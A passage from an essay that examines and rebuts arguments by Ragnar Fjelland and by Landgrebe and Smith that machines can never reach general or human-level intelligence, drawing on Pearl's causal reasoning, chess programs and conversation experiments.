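The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived Dreyfus's case in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He accepted that neural networks could acquire some tacit knowledge, as AlphaGo had, but argued that machines with general intelligence are impossible in principle because "computers are not in the world". He relied partly on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together and knowing what happens to one if you change the other. A falling barometer is followed by rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. A learner that only collects observations may never discover this difference, which people learn by acting.

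Fjelland was right that observation alone often can't settle what causes what. But text contains reports of what people did and what happened next, and software agents can now run experiments. An agent can change one line of a program and run it again to see what the change causes. Fjelland could answer that a computer's files are a small part of the human world, and that an agent hasn't grown up in a culture. But that answer would limit his conclusion to human-like intelligence, and a machine could do most intellectual jobs without it.

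Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith offer a mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). They say human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings. Such systems keep changing, and so do the rules by which their parts interact, so past data are never a fair sample of the future. In their view, mathematicians therefore can't write equations that predict these systems accurately, and a computer can run only what mathematics can express. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine will equal human intelligence, and specifically that none will master conversation.

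The weak step is the inference that if we can't predict a system, we can't build a machine that matches what it can do. Nobody can calculate what a particular person will say next, but a machine in a conversation needs only one of the many acceptable replies. Likewise, a chess program can beat Kasparov without being able to predict his moves. By 2026, judges in several experiments could not reliably tell a language model from a person, including in colloquial Finnish. Landgrebe and Smith can say that longer and more demanding conversations would expose the machine, and Kapor needs the same to be true to win his bet. Their point about data from the past is sounder, and applies to a robot in a kitchen unlike any in its training or a model asked about a custom that arose last month. But people are also often wrong about situations new to them, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that machines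 can't learn from their mistakes as people do, which doesn't follow from the limits of old data.
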